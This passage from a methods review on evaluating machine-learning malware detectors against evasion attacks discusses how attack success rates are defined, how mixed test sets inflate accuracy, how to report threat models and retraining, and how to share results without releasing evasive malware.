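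Every paper reviewed had at least three of the mistakes. Counting partial cases, 90% had sampling bias: their data didn't represent what the system would meet in use. In 73%, the researchers trained on information they wouldn't have in practice, such as files newer than the ones being tested. More than half had an unsuitable threat model. The papers discussed only 22% of the mistakes the reviewers found.

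Arp and colleagues chose the papers to cover a range of topics, not at random, so these percentages are not estimates for the whole field. The papers' authors were more lenient than the reviewers. Arp and colleagues contacted 135 of them, and the 49 who replied saw, on average, 2.8 of the ten mistakes in their own work. The most useful finding for reporting is that the reviewers sometimes couldn't tell whether a paper contained a mistake, because it didn't explain how the researchers had split the data or chosen the detector's settings.

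Chow and colleagues surveyed 527 papers and 42 Android datasets, and found that 40 of the datasets broke at least three of the five recommendations about dates, time splits, app markets, label thresholds and size. Only seven datasets had been tested on more than one time split, and no dataset came with a reason for its size. The survey began with papers at the same four conferences that cited either of two early, widely used datasets. It then added the top 100 Google Scholar results for "Android Malware Detection" and traced citations to each further dataset found.

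The 95% figure is high partly because the recommendations are strict. One requires a VirusTotal threshold of exactly two engines, although the evidence for that number is weak, so a dataset with a clearly documented threshold of four breaks it. The survey is good evidence that researchers leave important choices unexplained, but it doesn't show that 95% of the datasets give misleading results.

Differences in evaluation may also explain contradictory findings in intrusion detection, the neighbouring field of spotting attacks on networks. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, reviewed 151 works and found careful studies that rank the same kinds of algorithm differently. One puts random forests first with 99.9% accuracy, ahead of two types of neural network at 98%, while others put neural networks first. Le argues that differences in the studies'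 designs can change a score by more than the gaps between the algorithms. This is plausible, but confirming it would require running all the algorithms under one design. Le also admits that the review, meant as a guide to good method, fails its own reporting standard because it omits the full search record.

### Which files the attack success rate counts

An attack success rate is the number of files that evade a detector after modification, divided by a number of files attacked. Papers divide by different numbers:

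- All malware submitted to the detector. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, use this definition.
- Only malware that the detector flagged before modification. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), *PhantomCall* (2026) and Herzog and colleagues use this one.
- Only malware that every detector in the comparison flagged before modification. Li and colleagues used this common set in their April 2026 study.

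An attack success rate calculated over all submitted malware can make a weak detector look robust. The total includes files that the detector missed before the attack modified them. If those files don't count as successes, the success rate can't exceed the detection rate on unmodified malware. One detector in Jurečková and colleagues' study flagged 96% of unmodified malware from the DCRat family, and the attack success rate was also 96%. If all the successes came from files that the detector had flagged, the attack worked on every flagged file.

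Calculating the evasion rate only over files the detector flagged before modification separates the effect of the attack from the detector's ordinary misses. But each detector is then tested on a different set of files, and one that recognises only the most obvious malware may score well because that malware is hard to disguise.

A common set removes this difference, which makes it the best of the three for comparing how much the same attack affects several detectors. But the weakest detector largely determines which files are in it. Li and colleagues' dataset has 1,337 malicious files for September 2024, but at the strictest threshold the common set for that month had only 54. Adding one very weak detector can therefore change the success rate for all the others. The common set also leaves out the harder malware that only the better detectors caught, so it doesn't show whether they still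 catch it after an attack.

### A lower success rate with fewer detections

Suppose two detectors have the same false positive rate and are tested on the same 1,000 malicious files. Detector A flags 900 files before they are modified to evade detection and 450 afterwards. Detector B flags 600 before and 420 afterwards. A's original 900 include all of the 600 files that B flagged, and A still flags 420 of those 600 after modification.

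| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, files flagged before modification | 50% | 30% |
| Attack success, all submitted files | 45% | 18% |
| Attack success, common set of 600 files | 30% | 30% |
| Detection under attack, all 1,000 files | 45% | 42% |

Detector A catches more malware than detector B both before and after the attack, yet B looks better on two of the three attack success rates and equal on the third. A loses more detections because it detected more malware before the attack.

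When the success rate counts only files flagged before modification, a reader can work out the last row:

detection under attack = ordinary detection × (1 − attack success rate)

For A this gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and for B 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The formula assumes that both rates were measured on the same malware at the same threshold, and that files missed at first stay missed. With a common set, the formula gives only a rough estimate.

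Published results show the same pattern. Herzog and colleagues tested DeepDrebin+, a DeepDrebin variant that attackers cannot evade by adding content. Its attack success rate was 0%, but its F1 score under attack was 13.1%. With regular retraining, DRMD had a higher F1 score, 32.3%, even though attackers evaded it 26% of the time. F1 also depends on false alarms, so the parallel isn't exact, but ranking by attack success alone would have put the less useful detector first.

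### Accuracy on a mixture of original and modified files

Some papers add modified malware to the original test set and report accuracy on the mixture. Jurečková and colleagues did this for three malware families. For the Mokes family, the attack succeeded on 95.83% of files, yet the detector's accuracy on the mixture, which they call the adversarial test set, was 68%.

The published percentages for Mokes fit a test set of 48 malicious and 52 benign files, all of which the detector labelled correctly, plus 46 modified files that evaded it. The two modified files it still caught appear to be missing from that set. The table shows how accuracy changes with the choice of test files when the detector and attack stay the same. The third row is hypothetical and assumes no false alarms.

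| Files in the test | Correct | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 malicious and 52 benign originals | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| The same, plus 46 evasive variants | 100 | 146 | 68% |
| 48 malicious and 520 benign originals, plus 46 evasive variants | 568 | 614 | 93% |
| All 48 modified malicious files | 2 | 48 | 4% |

Only the last row shows how well the detector withstands the attack. A tester can raise accuracy on a mixture as much as they like by adding benign files. The detection rate on the mixture is also misleading, because the originals make up at least half of the malware. Even if every modified file evades the detector, the rate cannot fall below half of the ordinary detection rate.

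A robustness report should give separate results for original and modified files. If testers combine them and add only the variants that evade a detector, each detector gets a different test set. After Jurečková and colleagues retrained the Mokes detector once, only three variants evaded it, so its test set had 103 files instead of 146.

### Reporting the data and the threshold

A robustness report should state where the malware and goodware came from, which kind of date it uses, and how the files got their labels. Otherwise readers can mistake a difference between datasets for a difference between detectors. Arp and colleagues trained Drebin on benign apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese markets, and it detected 96.4% of the malware in a test set from the same sources. When all the apps came from Google Play, it detected 84.6%. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so reporting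 accuracy alone would have hidden most of the change.

The report should also state how many files the label rule excludes. Arp and colleagues advise against removing files with uncertain labels from a test set.

The class ratio affects precision both before and during an attack. Suppose detector A wrongly flags 1% of benign files and is tested on 1,000 malicious files mixed with 99,000 benign ones. It raises 990 false alarms with or without the attack, but its correct alarms fall from 900 to 450, so precision falls from 48% to 31%. With only 1,000 benign files, precision would fall from 99% to 98%, and the attack would seem to have little effect on the work of the analyst who checks the alarms.

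Testers should set the detection threshold before the attack, use it for both original and modified files, and report the false positive rate on the test files. If they lower the threshold after seeing which modified files evaded detection, the detector will catch more of them but also raise more false alarms.

### Reporting the attack

A report should state the full threat model, because otherwise readers may mistake the result of a weak attack for evidence of a strong detector.

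Stating the attacker's budget is just as important. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* reports attack success by the number of bytes changed, because its attacks eventually succeed every time against undefended models. A 100% success rate wouldn't distinguish a model that fails after ten changed bytes from one that fails after 10,000.

Time is another useful measure. *PhantomCall* counts successful evasions per hour, on the grounds that an attack that takes hours poses a different risk from one that takes minutes. This rate depends on the equipment; Li and colleagues, for example, ran their program attack with 30 parallel workers. A report should therefore state the hardware and number of queries along with the time.

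Average query counts can mislead because they often cover only successful attacks. Jurečková and colleagues report that repeated retraining raised the average for the Strab family from 31 queries to 3,118. But after retraining, the attack succeeded on only 1.89% of the malicious test files, which is consistent with one file out of 53, so the second average would describe a single evasion. A report should also give the number of queries spent on files that never evaded the detector.

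Testers also need evidence that the variants work, so that they don't count broken files as successful evasions. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* and *PhantomCall* both report the share of evasive variants that keep the original malware's behaviour. If an attack evades the detector with 80% of files and 75% of those variants still work, its success rate with working malware is 60%. The report should state how many variants the testers checked and how they compared behaviour, because a program that still starts may no longer do anything harmful.

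### Reporting the results

The safest way to avoid confusion over denominators is to publish the counts: how many files the testers submitted, how many the detector flagged at first, how many they attacked, how many evaded it, and how many of the evading files still worked. Readers can then calculate whichever rate they need.

A report that gives a formula may also need to define its terms. Ponte and colleagues define the detection rate at a given budget as the number of variants within that budget that the detector still flags, divided by the size of the set of variants. They don't make clear whether the set includes variants that exceed the budget. If it does, the rate would start near zero and rise as the budget grows, the opposite of what their description implies.

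#### Failed and unfinished attacks

Leaving out failures can greatly raise a success rate. *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors Using Control Flow Graphs* (2026) reports two rates for the same attack, 87.72% across all attempts and 97.24% without the files that "could not be improved". In another setting, the rates were 69.88% and as high as 97%. With those files excluded, the attack looks almost equally successful in both settings, although it failed on many more files in the second.

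An attack that runs out of time because the detector is slow is unfinished, not failed, and isn't evidence that the detector can resist it. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 files evade a detector, 200 remain flagged after a complete search and 200 searches do not finish. The success rate is between 60% and 80%, depending on how many of the unfinished searches would have succeeded. Leaving out the unfinished searches gives 75%, which hides this uncertainty. The certifiable detectors in EXE-Bench are an extreme case, since none of the direct attacks on them could be run.

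#### Results for each period and family

An average over malware families can hide large differences between them. Jurečková and colleagues retrained a separate detector for each family on one round of evasive variants and then attacked it again. The second attack succeeded on 6.25% of Mokes files, 45.28% of Strab files and 90% of DCRat files. The average of 47% is close to the result for Strab but far from the other two.

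Monthly results show whether robustness declines, but some months may have too few detections for a reliable rate. Some of Herzog and colleagues' detectors flagged only a handful of malicious apps in a month. For the tests with retraining, they therefore divided the total number of successful attacks across all months by the total number of apps flagged before modification. A paper can report this combined rate and also publish the monthly counts, so that readers can look for a decline.

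#### Uncertainty

Training and attacks often involve random choices, so a single run may give an unusually good or bad result. Herzog and colleagues repeated each experiment five times with different random seeds and reported the standard deviation. For a few detectors, including Drebin, it was zero to one decimal place. Those runs gave nearly the same result, but another sample of malware could still give a different one.

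Sampling error is large when there are few files. After repeated retraining, none of the roughly 48 modified Mokes files evaded Jurečková and colleagues' detector, compared with three after a single round. Zero out of 48 is compatible with a true evasion rate of up to about 6%, so the Mokes results alone don't show that the extra rounds helped. The extra rounds clearly helped against DCRat, where the evasion rate fell from 90% to zero.

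When two detectors are tested on the same files, the uncertainty in the difference between them depends on how often they disagree. In the earlier example, A catches 30 more files than B after the attack. If A alone catches 50 files and B alone catches 20, the 95% margin of error is about 16 files, and A is probably better. If A alone catches 200 and B alone catches 170, the margin is about 38, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The overall detection rates are 45% and 42% in both cases, so readers need the result for each file to tell the two cases apart.

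#### Retraining

A report should say how often the detector is retrained, how many new labels it receives, and whether attacked files enter the training data. It should also say whether the testers attacked the detector again after each update. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a result applies to one version of the detector or to the detector as it is updated over time.

The amount of retraining can reverse the conclusion. For DCRat, one round lowered the attack success rate only from 96% to 90%, and a tester who stopped there would have judged the method a failure. Jurečková and colleagues kept retraining, each time adding variants made against the latest version of the detector, and the rate fell to zero. Herzog and colleagues' tests of DRMD showed that letting attacked files into the training data can also change the result greatly.

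### Sharing test material without releasing evasive files

Other researchers need enough material to check a result, but publishing working evasive malware would help attackers. For unmodified files, the usual solution is to publish digital fingerprints, which researchers with VirusTotal access can use to retrieve the files. Chow and colleagues did this for Hypercube, the Android dataset they built following their own recommendations.

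Researchers who rebuild a dataset may recover more files from one class than from the other. When Ponte and colleagues tried to retrieve the labelled EMBER files, they recovered all but eight of the 400,000 malicious files but only 87% of the benign ones, so the share of malware rose from 50% to 53%. Researchers should therefore report how many files of each class they recovered.

Readers can't use fingerprints to obtain new evasive variants, because nobody else has the files. Uploading the variants to VirusTotal would make them retrievable, but would also give working evasive malware to anyone with download access. A safer option is to publish a table with one row for each original file. Each row could give the file's fingerprint, family and date, the detector's score before and after the attack, how much the attack changed the file, the number of queries, and whether the variant still worked.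 Readers could then recalculate the rates and compare detectors file by file without receiving any variants.

Such a table is not enough to test a new detector. Publishing the variants' feature values would allow further tests only of detectors that use those features, and attackers might learn from them which changes work. Researchers may therefore have good reason to share the values only on request.

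The same applies to attack software. Herzog and colleagues' attacks used material that is available only on request from its original authors. Li and colleagues obtained the attack software from *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* this way and could check it against the original MalConv model and threshold before using it on their own detector. Without such an arrangement, others may be unable to repeat the work. Ponte and colleagues could not exactly reproduce some attacks used in earlier adversarial training because the attacks were unreleased or had missing parts.

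Sharing on request depends on authors replying and being able to judge which requests are legitimate. Alternatively, a trusted laboratory could keep the attack software and test detectors that developers submit. This suits adaptive testing, which needs new variants for each detector, whereas a collection of old variants would provide only a transfer test. However, developers must hand over their detectors, and outsiders cannot fully inspect the attack. The laboratory could reduce the second problem by publishing its threat model, budgets and counts, and by letting a few independent researchers examine the software.

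### The case for and against a single score

Anyone choosing a detector has to weigh accuracy, robustness and speed. A combined score makes that weighting explicit and gives developers less opportunity to advertise only their best result. Ponte and colleagues, whose EXE-Bench score averages four measures, checked whether those measures rank the 30 detectors similarly. They found moderate agreement, with a Kendall's W of 0.48 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and argue that this is enough to make the average meaningful as a summary.

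An average score can hide a failure in one area behind a strength in another. In EXE-Bench, ResNet18 is among the easiest detectors to evade, but it ranks above the byte-deletion version of BBDnn because it is much faster.

The ranking also depends on how the measures are combined. Byte-deletion BBDnn is 22nd of 30 detectors by average score, but joint eighth when Ponte and colleagues average each detector's ranks on the four measures. Averaging ranks limits the penalty for being extremely slow, but ignores the size of the gaps between neighbouring detectors.

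Even the formula for one measure contains a value judgement. In EXE-Bench, a detector that takes 0.14 seconds per file gets a speed score about 0.13 lower than one that takes no time. That lowers the average as much as losing 13 points of F1 on the held-out test. Few users would accept so many extra errors to save 0.14 seconds per file.

Minimum requirements avoid some of these trade-offs. A buyer could rule out detectors that are too slow or raise too many false alarms, then compare detection under attack among the rest. Alternatively, a buyer could discard only the detectors that another detector beats on every measure. Herzog and colleagues compared F1 with and without an attack in this way, and MalSets was the only remaining detector that the attacker never evaded. This method needs no weights, but it may leave several detectors to choose from.

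A combined score is most useful when its weights suit a stated use and the testers choose them before seeing the results. The report should also give the separate measures, because a user who cares more about robustness than speed may need a different detector from the one ranked first.
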